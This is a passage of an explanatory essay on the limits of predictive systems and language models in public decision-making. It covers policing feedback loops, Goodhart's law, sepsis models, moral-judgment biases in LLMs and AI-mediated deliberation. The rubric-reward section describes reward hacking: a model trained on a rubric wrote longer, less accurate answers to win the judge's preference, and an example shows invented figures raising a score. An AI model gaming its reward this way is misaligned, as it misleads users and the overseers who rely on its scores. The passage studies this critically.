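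The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would defeat themselves because people would react to them. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, independently, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied that some forecast will still come true after publication, provided the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) extends this result to cases with jumps by letting the forecaster choose between predictions at random, and gives an efficient way to find such predictions.

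He also shows that such forecasts can be useless. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. Forecasts that hover around 50% match the outcomes almost perfectly but give no idea what will happen in any one case. A forecast of 0% or 100%, by contrast, would be right 99% of the time. These are theoretical results, not findings about forecasts in use.

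### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Computer scientists call this problem selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) note in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that parole boards learn about reoffending only among prisoners they released.

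Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records. A parole board releases the 40 who make a good impression at interview, and eight of them, or 20%, reoffend. Of the 60 who stay in prison, half would have reoffended if released. The true rate for this record is 38%, but a model trained on released prisoners will predict 20%. Testing won't expose the error, because the test data also contain only released prisoners, and for them 20% is correct. If the state then lets the model decide and releases all 100, nearly twice as many will reoffend as it predicted.

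A benefits office has the same problem with the claims it never checks, but it can check a small random sample of them, which takes some staff time and bothers some honest claimants. A parole board can hardly release people at random. If cases reach strict and lenient members more or less by chance, the board can compare the results of their decisions, but it still learns nothing about prisoners whom even the most lenient member would keep in prison.

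### Two districts with equal crime

Police forces face both problems when they use records that earlier patrols helped create to decide where to patrol. In a simple mathematical model by Ensign and colleagues, one officer covers two districts and each day visits one of them with a probability equal to its share of the recorded incidents. The officer has a fixed chance of discovering a crime there, and each discovery adds one incident to that district's record.

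Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, but district A starts with 60 recorded incidents and district B with 40, perhaps because the police used to patrol A more. If the officer discovers a crime on half of all days, the expected records are as follows.

| | Records in A | Records in B | Gap | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60% |
| After 200 days | 120 | 80 | 40 | 60% |
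| After 1,000 days | 360 | 240 | 120 | 60% |

The gap grows sixfold although the districts are identical. A's expected share stays at 60%, so on average the patrols preserve the original imbalance without making it proportionally worse. In any single run, early chance results also have a lasting effect. Ensign and colleagues show that the share eventually settles at a random value whose probabilities depend only on the starting records. If those records are 60 and 40, the share will usually settle between 50% and 70%. If they are three and two, it could easily settle anywhere from 20% to 90%, and B has nearly a one-in-three chance of ending up with most of the patrols. An officer who chose a district by tossing a fair coin would eventually find out that the crime rates are equal.

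The loop does run away when crime rates differ even slightly. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B, even though B has only 52% of the crime.

These results assume that the police keep only a count of incidents, that officers discover crime at its true rate, and that patrols don't deter crime. They also leave out crimes that residents report. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, and residents report crime at its true rate, the formula sends 54% of patrols to B, which is close to B's share of the crime. The alarming earlier result therefore depends heavily on leaving out residents' reports. But this calculation doesn't account for areas where residents may report less because they distrust the police.

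Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If officers spend 90% of their time in one district, the force should discard 90% of the incidents they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in the other. They tested this in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, using data from Oakland, California. Without the correction, the program's allocations swung widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right proportions. With it, they fluctuated around the right proportions, still with a lot of noise. The correction assumes that discoveries follow true crime rates. It is also meant to send each district patrols in proportion to its crime, a policy that residents might dispute.

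### When people adapt to the score

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A loan applicant can improve a credit score by paying off a debt, which lowers the risk of default. An applicant can also improve it by borrowing money from a cousin until the bank has checked the balance. If enough people do this, the balance will no longer predict much. The bank can retrain its model to rely on something else, but applicants can then adapt to that.

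Wang and colleagues illustrate the law with a score that American transplant officials once considered. OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), from the network that runs the country's organ waiting lists, suggested ranking patients partly by "life years from transplant" (LYFT), which is how much longer a patient could expect to live with a particular kidney than on dialysis. Younger patients would tend to rank higher. Wang and colleagues argue that patients with kidney disease would then have less reason to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed earlier would have a better chance of a transplant.

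Nobody could observe this effect, because the score never came into use. The incentive also seems rather weak, since a patient would have to accept kidney failure for a better place in the queue. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) gives complexity as the reason for dropping the score. A patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, and hospitals worried that they couldn't keep everyone's medical tests up to date.

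American kidney allocation now uses a simpler survival score based on age, time on dialysis, diabetes and earlier transplants. These four facts are hard to fake, but they don't describe a patient very well. In an example from *Fixing a Mismatch*, a 27-year-old diabetic with two failed transplants and eight years of dialysis gets the same score as a 64-year-old who is waiting for a first transplant and hasn't yet needed dialysis.

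### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, along with a model that warns staff about sepsis. When Epic released the model, it reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Wang and colleagues recount that an outside study in 2021 found an AUC of only 0.63.

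The problem extends beyond that hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a combined score of 0.65 across three studies with 922,754 patients. Results varied widely, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a test score is a good estimate of a model's error on new cases if the test cases are numerous, played no part in building the model, and come from the same distribution as the new ones. The last condition does not hold when the model is used in a hospital with different patients or habits, or in a court in a place with less crime. Wang and colleagues mention the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for assessing defendants' risk. Some courts use it where violent reoffending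 is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, and its thresholds there lead courts to hold too many people before trial.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest further reasons for Epic's trouble, including the first version's use of antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a warning that relies on the order may come too late to help.

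Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis, roughly twice the first version's share. The threshold needed ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so one hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

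The second version is clearly better, but the comparison may slightly overstate its advantage. Staff saw its alerts during the study, while the first version ran silently. The study defines sepsis as organ trouble plus a suspected infection, counting an infection as suspected when doctors take a culture and give antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore help make the patient a recorded case. An alert could also lead to early treatment that prevents organ trouble, and it would then count as false.

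Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by hiding the second version's scores from staff. Using a similar definition of sepsis, they found an AUC of 0.89 over 198,494 visits, which suggests that the alerts didn't distort the other study much. They then scored the same predictions against two more official definitions.

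| Definition | Main use | Share of visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its alarms were right more often under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients meet that definition. A hospital manager could honestly report any of these results, but none of them shows whether fewer patients died.

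### Whether there is a final test

Even if open-ended problems have no final test, as Rittel and Webber argued, researchers can test narrower claims, such as whether an alert reduced deaths on certain wards over six months. In a randomised trial, they choose by lottery which patients, officials or whole offices get the system. The groups then differ only by chance at the start, so a large enough difference in deaths is good evidence that the system caused it. Georgia State's randomised trial of advising followed its students for six years.

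A staged roll-out is often easier to arrange. An agency introduces the system in a few offices at a time, ideally in random order, and uses the offices still waiting as the comparison. This separates the system's effect from changes common to every office, such as a recession. But the comparison ends when the last office joins, so effects that take years to appear are easy to miss.

Before-and-after studies cost less but give weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues cite one in which deaths fell after hospitals adopted a different sepsis warning system, and a 67% fall in pretrial detention in New Jersey after the state introduced risk scores for defendants in 2017. But they warn that such scores often arrive with other reforms, including changes in how prosecutors work, so it is hard to tell what the scores contributed. Even a comparison of nearly identical pupils in Wisconsin left the effect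 of the dropout labels uncertain.

A trial can also mislead when the system affects people outside the group that gets it. Suppose 200 jobseekers are competing for 110 vacancies, and 55 in each half would find work without a programme. An agency uses a model to pick the best training for 100 of them, chosen at random, and 60 find jobs, compared with 50 of the rest. The trial shows a gain of ten percentage points, but the total number in work is still 110, because the trained jobseekers took vacancies that others would have filled. Researchers can detect this by randomising whole towns and comparing total employment, but that requires many towns and a lot of money.

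Later effects are harder to measure. A trial tests one version of a model, used by staff who have just learned it, on people who haven't yet adapted to it. Afterward, developers may retrain the model, applicants may learn what raises their scores, and staff may stop reading the alerts. Repeating the trial would help, but each repetition covers only a limited period.

Rittel and Webber were right that no single test can settle whether a policy has worked, but they were too pessimistic about what planners can learn along the way and about undoing mistakes. Amsterdam tried its welfare model on real applicants for a few months and then stopped using it, which a city can't do with a freeway. The applicants the model wrongly flagged were still investigated, so the trial did some harm, but much less than the model would have done if the fault had been found only after years of use.

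Trials also can't determine which outcome matters most. When the American transplant network was choosing how to allocate kidneys, it simulated several options. UNOS (2012), which runs the network, presented the simulation results among others.

| Ranking method | Life-years gained | Share of kidneys going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Life years from transplant | 25,794 | 29% |
| Matching donors and patients by age | 14,044 | 45% |
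| Best fifth of kidneys to patients with the longest expected survival | 8,380 | 52% |

The network proposed the last option, which gained the fewest life-years. It had rejected age matching after hearing that it might count as age discrimination, and it wanted to avoid substantially reducing any group's access to kidneys. Freeman, Matas and colleagues reported in *Moving kidney allocation forward* that transplant surgeons had also reached no clear agreement on the role that life years from transplant should play. A trial could have replaced the simulated figures with real ones, but patients aged 30 and 65 might still have disagreed about which option was fair.

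## Whether large language models escape these limits

Unlike the systems described so far, which each answer one question chosen in advance, a large language model accepts almost any question, however vague. If a head teacher writes that too many pupils are leaving early and asks what to do, a model can reply with questions about which pupils are leaving, where they live and when the problem began. It can suggest that the cause may be the bus timetable rather than the pupils. It can also propose restoring an old route, starting lessons later or paying for taxis, without being given a list of options.

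The claim that AI handles only tame problems is therefore out of date, and so is some more recent criticism. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, counts language models among systems built for one kind of task and likens them to parrots that recombine words by statistical rules. This account is hard to reconcile with models that prove new theorems. Simon's idea that a machine could work like his architect has held up better, since a model does roughly this when it asks a question, reads the reply and revises its plan.

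An open-ended problem requires a good response, someone who can tell that it is good, and someone entitled to choose it. A large language model could become much better at suggesting responses without making it any easier to judge them or to settle who may choose.

### Goals that a program can check

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then improve them by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the training software makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If a question $x$ has a known answer $a(x)$, a simple program can do the scoring. The reward for a response $y$ is

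$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer in } y \text{ matches } a(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Developers can score millions of attempts at maths problems this way without anyone reading them. For programming tasks, a program runs the model's code and checks whether the code passes a set of tests.

A checkable goal also lets people trust a result without trusting the model. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that under the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid that starts out smooth and at rest can develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving finite values, within a finite time. The Next Web had earlier reported that the search for the proof took about 10,000 agents, or working copies of a model, 88 hours. According to its article *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent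 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verifying it. Anyone can repeat the check.

Lean confirms that the steps prove the theorem as written, but people still have to judge whether it is the theorem they wanted. The Next Web notes that the published result is narrower than the announcement suggested. OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also disagree about how the work began, and a proof checker cannot settle that dispute.

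A school district that set 10,000 AI agents to work on reducing early leaving would receive many proposals, and someone would have to find out which ones worked. Georgia State's trial of one advising programme took six years, and its results can still be interpreted in more than one way.

### How far the gains carry over

Training on checkable tasks might still make a model better at everything else. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with 4 billion parameters. They trained copies of it on 5,000 prompts each and varied both the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies got their reward from a program that checked the answers to maths problems. Others got it from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between answers, which scored the whole response by estimating how much people would like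 it.

The maths column below gives the percentage of correct answers on a standard test. The other two columns come from tests of open-ended conversation and give the percentage of comparisons that the model won against another model, according to a judging model.

| Training | Maths | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths prompts, checked answers | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
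| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half maths and half chat prompts, reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training a model on maths problems with checkable answers raised its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversation, from 4.3 to 29.9. But training on chat prompts with a reward model raised the score to 61.2, and improved the model's maths almost as much as the maths training had. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, reached only 30.3.

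The models were small, and a language model judged their conversation. The test requests were ordinary chat, which is much easier to judge than a housing policy. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that writes strong proofs must give equally strong policy advice.

### Marking against a rubric

A reward model gives a score without saying what the score is for. Developers who want something more explicit can use a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and mark how important each one was. A judging model then decides which criteria a response meets. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

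$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A maths problem with a known answer is the special case of a single criterion.

Suppose a rubric for the head teacher's question gives 1.0 points for considering causes outside the pupil, 0.7 for comparing costs and 0.3 for citing another district's experience. An answer that discusses the bus and another district but ignores costs scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. If the model adds a sentence of invented costs, the score rises to 1, unless the judge notices or another criterion requires accurate figures.

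Gunjal and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and tested them on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which grades answers against rubrics written by doctors. A version trained on a judge's overall mark out of ten scored 23.9%. A version trained with rubrics scored 35.9%, or 32.0% if the rubric's author had not seen a good reference answer. For both rubric scores, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark, which generally worked better than adding up weighted marks for each criterion. A test that uses rubrics favours a model trained on them, but rubric training also brought a smaller gain on multiple-choice science questions, so the model had learned more than how to satisfy a checklist.

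With enough training, though, a model may mainly learn what the rubric rewards. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that seemed to improve greatly. A judge using the rubric preferred the trained version to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including particular statements, so the trained model wrote longer answers that made many claims but were less accurate than before. This is another example of Goodhart's law, like that of the loan applicant.

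One partial remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that this raised the scores given by a stronger judge, which was not used in training, by up to 3% on one test and 7% on another. The method also narrowed the gap between that judge's scores and those of the judge used in training.

Doctors can probably agree on most of what a good answer about a medicine should contain, but whoever writes a rubric for answers about housing policy has to decide how much lower rents matter compared with new building, or present tenants compared with future ones. That decision is what Rittel and Webber called the wicked part of the job, and the trained model will then apply the same priorities in its answers to everyone who asks.

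### Advice that changes with the wording

A model's advice can be good on average and still be hard to rely on if it changes with the form of the question. Suppose a council is deciding whether to keep a bus route. An official might ask a model "Should we renew it?" if the route will lapse without a vote, or "Should we cancel it?" if the route will continue without one. A model that answers no to both questions has advised ending the route in the first case and keeping it in the second.

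Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder first released *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* in 2024, and a journal published it in 2025. They gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the dilemmas that set a moral rule against the best overall result, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The researchers reworded the dilemmas for a second experiment with 474 people, and used everyday quarrels from Reddit for a third with 491.

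404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that when a question was about helping others, people chose the unselfish option about half the time, whether or not it meant changing course. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant changing course, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. They had a separate bias towards the word "no". In the Reddit cases, reversing the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7.

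The biases probably come from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, explains that the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, while the version without that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. Maier concluded that asking people how much they like a model's answers isn't enough to reveal such faults, presumably because each answer looks sensible by itself.

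Newer models do better in some respects. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 218 dilemmas, each in two forms. In one, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend will end its suffering if the driver asks. In the other, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. A model that answers no to both asking and objecting lets the deer suffer in the first case and die quickly in the second. The table gives the results for six of the models.

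| Model | Inaction in both forms | Action in both forms | Same outcome in both forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |

Within each of three model families, the larger version was less biased towards inaction. Newer models weren't always more consistent. GPT-4o, released in 2024, did better than the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. The dilemmas were also harder than most, because Lee and colleagues kept only those on which a model gave conflicting answers when it played five schools of moral philosophy. Inaction in both forms was less common in a random sample of dilemmas.

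Telling eight of the models to reason before answering cut their average rate of inaction in both forms from 30% to 14%. But the rate of action in both forms rose from 6% to 14%, so some of the bias had only changed direction. Asking models for a first answer and then for the best case against it raised inaction in both forms to 40%.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, looked for the cause by separately changing the answer word, the order of the options and the meaning of "yes". The experiment covered ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models at 23 settings, with 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas. Every setting showed at least one such bias. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, reversing the question moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers by 0.91 without reasoning and by about 0.2 with it. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the same test, but when Huang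 replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it favoured whichever option expressed approval, by 0.42 without reasoning and 0.22 with the most reasoning.

Most of the trouble disappeared when the models could answer in their own words. They committed to one course of action in 97.5% of their answers. Two other models classified the answers and never assigned the same answer to opposite courses. The positions also agreed well with ratings that the models gave separately. This doesn't make the positions wise, and Huang's models predate GPT-6 Astra. But it suggests that an agency brings back one of the older systems' weaknesses when it forces a language model to answer yes or no.

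### What a word covers

Courts face questions of this form whenever a dispute turns on whether a word in a contract or law covers the case. In one American case, the parties disputed whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as the "landscaping" that a contractor's insurance covered. Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the ordinary meaning of the word. In a concurring opinion, which gives a judge's own reasons for agreeing with the result, he argued that models are useful for this because they learn from text ranging from novels to gossip columns. In a later case he described their role as auxiliary, and the court still made the decision.

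Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether language models give consistent answers about insurance disputes when the question is reworded. They put 138 disputes to 15 models in nine wordings each, with changes as small as replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes". The model gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. A lawyer who wanted a particular answer could keep rewording the question until a model gave it.

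That figure makes the models look worse than they were. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that a man is not covered, and nobody tested people on all nine wordings. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least eight of the wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes. With its best wording, GPT-4 predicted the majority view of ordinary Americans 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". All 15 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers took the first word of each response as the answer, so the models had no chance to reason. The study is good evidence against relying on those models in that way, but weak evidence about current ones.

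A more consistent model could still settle too many questions of meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) is about words with several legitimate readings, such as "hate speech" or "qualified". A model often picks one reading and presents it as the answer. People do this too, but a court has to give reasons for its reading, and the loser can often appeal. One model may also settle a word's meaning for millions of people who never learn that there was a choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often pick one reading to be useful, but they want systems to show users the alternatives when the choice matters.

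The most striking public example Gur-Arieh and colleagues give is from Iowa, where a school district had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" in 2023. It used ChatGPT to screen the whole catalogue instead of reviewing every book by hand. Officials were still responsible for the result, but this comes much closer to letting a model decide than Newsom's question about landscaping. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also mention governments that are testing models to interpret regulations and give people guidance on the law. These models are used only for advice, but someone who decides not to apply for a benefit based on a chatbot's answer that they wouldn't qualify may never reach an official.

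Models may also narrow the range of ideas. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which models repeatedly gave the same few definitions of contested terms like "free speech", and the same few names when asked for prominent figures in a field. This evidence doesn't cover policies, but if proposals follow the same pattern, a hundred councils that consult similar models could each get a sensible but nearly identical list of options. That would weaken one advantage of having many councils, which is that they try different things.

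### Drafting a statement for a divided group

The best-known attempt to use language models to address disagreement itself is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. The members of a group write their opinions on a question, and one model uses these to draft several statements that the group might share, rather than proposing a policy of its own. A second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft, and the system uses these predictions to select a statement. The members criticise this statement, and the first model revises it.

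According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the project involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and used a specially trained version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. Participants rated the model's statements as clearer, fairer and more informative than those of human mediators, and their views converged more than in discussions without a mediator. The revised statements also incorporated objections from minorities. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's statements.

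That lead is modest, but even matching a human mediator would be useful, since few towns can hire mediators for thousands of residents. The experiment measured what people thought of the statements, not whether a government that acted on them would do any good. People may also endorse a statement because it is vague. Neighbours who disagree about a hostel for homeless people can all endorse a statement in favour of safe streets and compassion, and still disagree when someone proposes a site for the hostel.

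Critics object to the aim more than to the quality of the drafts. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe that the system is based on a misreading of Habermas, who didn't think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that choices about what the system optimises, what it learns from and how it combines opinions already reflect a view of what public debate is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that treating political conflict as a job for technology takes the politics out of it and weakens the organisations, such as parties and unions, through which people normally pursue it.

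Tessler and colleagues have since answered part of this criticism in a follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), where they point out that a mediator can have other aims. It could report that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and leave the disagreement for a vote or negotiation. That seems a better use of the method, because a clear account of where people disagree is valuable even if nobody changes their mind. As Palomo Hernández says, someone still has to choose the mediator's aim.

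A faster mediator doesn't give people more time to take part. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and it explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This would give far more people some kind of voice, but they would no longer hear their opponents' reasons and reconsider their own views unless their representatives reported back and they read the reports.

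### Who is entitled to choose

In *Will AI Solve Our Wicked Problems?*, Peter Levine (2026), a political philosopher at Tufts University, asks whether AI could resolve the problems Rittel and Webber described. He gives three reasons why they are hard. The first is lack of knowledge, since a school system, for example, has countless features and connections. A model that takes in a large part of society might help with that. The second is that they involve moral choices about what should happen, and the third is legitimacy, meaning who has the right to decide. When Levine put his question to ChatGPT, it replied that AI could optimise for values but "cannot choose them in a legitimate way".

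Levine doesn't find that reassuring, because the companies that make chatbots can change such replies. He compares a language model to a social institution, such as a market, a science or a body of law. Both take in a huge number of human judgements, process them by rules and produce results that no single person could have worked out. Societies already let such institutions settle questions about values, so he sees no reason in principle why a model couldn't produce answers to wicked problems too. He suspects a model's rules are worse than those of law or democracy, but admits he is biased.

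A citizen can appeal against a judgment or vote against a government, and science has procedures for challenging a published result. A resident who thinks a model gave too little weight to tenants has no comparable way to change its rules. A legislature could create one, perhaps by requiring councils to publish the advice they receive from models and hear objections to it. That procedure, rather than the model, would give the advice some standing.

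People who expect models to improve public decisions have a reasonable case on the other two points. Models can read more evidence than any committee, suggest options that officials have overlooked and summarise thousands of residents' comments. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* expresses the hope that they will also help marginalised groups take part. Officials have their own biases, as Amsterdam found when it tested its caseworkers, and tired people answer the same question inconsistently. None of this requires a model to make the final decision.

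Rehak's account of what models can do is out of date, but his criticism is still useful. He argues that every AI application contains political choices, and that describing the result as neutral optimisation hides them. This argument applies however good the technology is. If a model became the best policy adviser available, a council would have more reason to listen to it, but the residents who lost out would still be entitled to ask who had decided that their losses mattered less.

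Levine worries most that people will let models make such decisions without ever formally agreeing to it. Models answer instantly and cheaply, and people often can't show that their own answers are better, so they may get used to accepting the model's. They would then lose many jobs that consist of making decisions, and also the value of deciding for themselves. The Iowa district used ChatGPT because it had a law to obey and a whole library to check. Asking a chatbot what counts as a "sex act" could seem like a clerical step, although the law's supporters and opponents would probably both have said that this question was the main point of the dispute.

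## Deciding whether and how to use such systems

An agency has to decide whether to use a predictive system before it works out how to use one well. Many checklists for AI projects leave out that decision. Coston and colleagues criticise them for focusing on whether a team has taken every necessary step before release, because this assumes that the system will be released.

### Who has to make the case

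Wang and colleagues argue that people should regard predictive optimization as illegitimate until whoever wants to use it has justified it. Predictive optimization is their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. The term excludes rule-based systems, as well as software that allocates police patrols, because that software makes decisions about districts.

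Wang and colleagues read 387 news reports, research papers, contest descriptions and other documents, and found 47 applications. They chose eight for close study because these were widespread and could seriously affect people's lives. The eight include COMPAS, the Allegheny screening tool, HireVue's hiring software and the health tool that predicted costs. They looked for seven flaws in each. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, and the outcome a system predicts may not match what its users want to know. The people scored may differ from those in the training data. Social outcomes are hard to predict, error rates differ between groups, people have no effective way to contest a decision, and they may change their behaviour to get a better score. The researchers found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every application.

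That result is not decisive, because "partial" evidence can mean a study of a similar system or the researchers' own reasoning. The researchers also chose the eight cases for their consequences, so the cases can't show how common the flaws are among the other 39. But the same flaws appeared in lending, medicine and child protection, which is a good reason to expect them in new proposals too.

Wang and colleagues demand that developers and agencies, rather than campaigners, carry the burden of proof. *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, their summary for general readers, lists 27 questions that either side can use. At a minimum, a system must deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise. Efficiency may be the hardest to deliver, because an agency needs staff to explain each decision and review complaints properly, and the software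 was supposed to reduce the need for staff. Wang and colleagues would ask for more justification when a government makes the decision, when people can't go elsewhere, when the stakes are high, and when the system imposes a burden such as detention.

Human discretion has many of the same faults, so one could reply that it should face the same test. Wang and colleagues partly concede this. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including not making the decision at all, would itself cause serious harm. Applying that exception requires examining the alternatives as closely as the software.

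The standard of evidence should therefore be the same for both. It still seems fair to require whoever proposes the new system to collect the evidence, because they usually have the data and the budget, and because one faulty model can repeat its mistake in every office on the same day.

### A city with 1,000 homeless people

Suppose a vendor offers a city software that ranks homeless people by need. The city wants to "reduce homelessness", and should first write down what that means and who disagrees. Shopkeepers may want fewer tents in the centre, which the city could achieve by moving people to the outskirts. A charity wants the people in most danger indoors first. The hospital wants fewer emergency visits. A family sleeping on a cousin's floor wants the city to count them as homeless. Any target the vendor proposes will suit some of these people better than others.

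Next, the city should list what it could do without predicting anything. A formula from queueing theory helps here. If the situation is roughly steady, the number of people homeless at any time is

$$L = \lambda W$$

where $\lambda$ is the number who become homeless each month and $W$ is the average number of months they stay homeless. If 100 people become homeless each month and stay so for ten months, the city has 1,000 homeless people. It can reduce that number by preventing cases or by shortening them.

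To prevent cases, the city could pay the arrears of tenants whose landlords have applied to evict them, or stop hospitals and prisons from discharging people who have no address. If this prevented ten of the 100 monthly cases, the total would fall to 900. A landlord's application to the court identifies the household, so the city doesn't need a score to find it. The city might want a score later if it couldn't afford to help everyone with an eviction notice. To shorten cases, it could build or lease more flats.

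After that, the city can look for a well-defined part of the problem, such as matching households to vacant flats. A program can check the number of bedrooms, whether a wheelchair fits through the door, and legal restrictions. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) mentions buildings in Los Angeles that accept only veterans over 55. These rules concern recorded facts, so mistakes are easy to find and correct.

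Ranking people by need is harder, because people disagree about what "need" means. But the ranking can affect how many people are homeless. Suppose 100 flats become vacant each year. If they go to people who would otherwise have been homeless for another 36 months, they prevent 3,600 person-months of homelessness a year, which in the long run means 300 fewer homeless people at any time. If they go to people who would have found somewhere within four months, the figure is about 33. An accurate forecast of how long each person would stay homeless would therefore be useful, provided the new tenants keep their flats. But ranking people by that forecast would put a mother with a baby at the back of the queue if she was likely to find a room by spring. The city has to decide whether that is acceptable, since the forecast only estimates how long she would be homeless.

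The city also can't use the ranking to decide what to build. If large families wait for years because no flat has four bedrooms, better scores will only change which large family waits longest. Records of who is waiting, and for what, would be more useful, though they leave out people who never applied.

An official in the Seattle area said in PubliCola's *New Standards for Housing Homeless, Aimed at Addressing Racial Bias* (2022) that ranking people for housing as the region then did would be unnecessary if there were enough housing. A city that spends a year improving its ranking system should at least know how many additional flats the same money could have bought.

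### How a shortage magnifies a ranking

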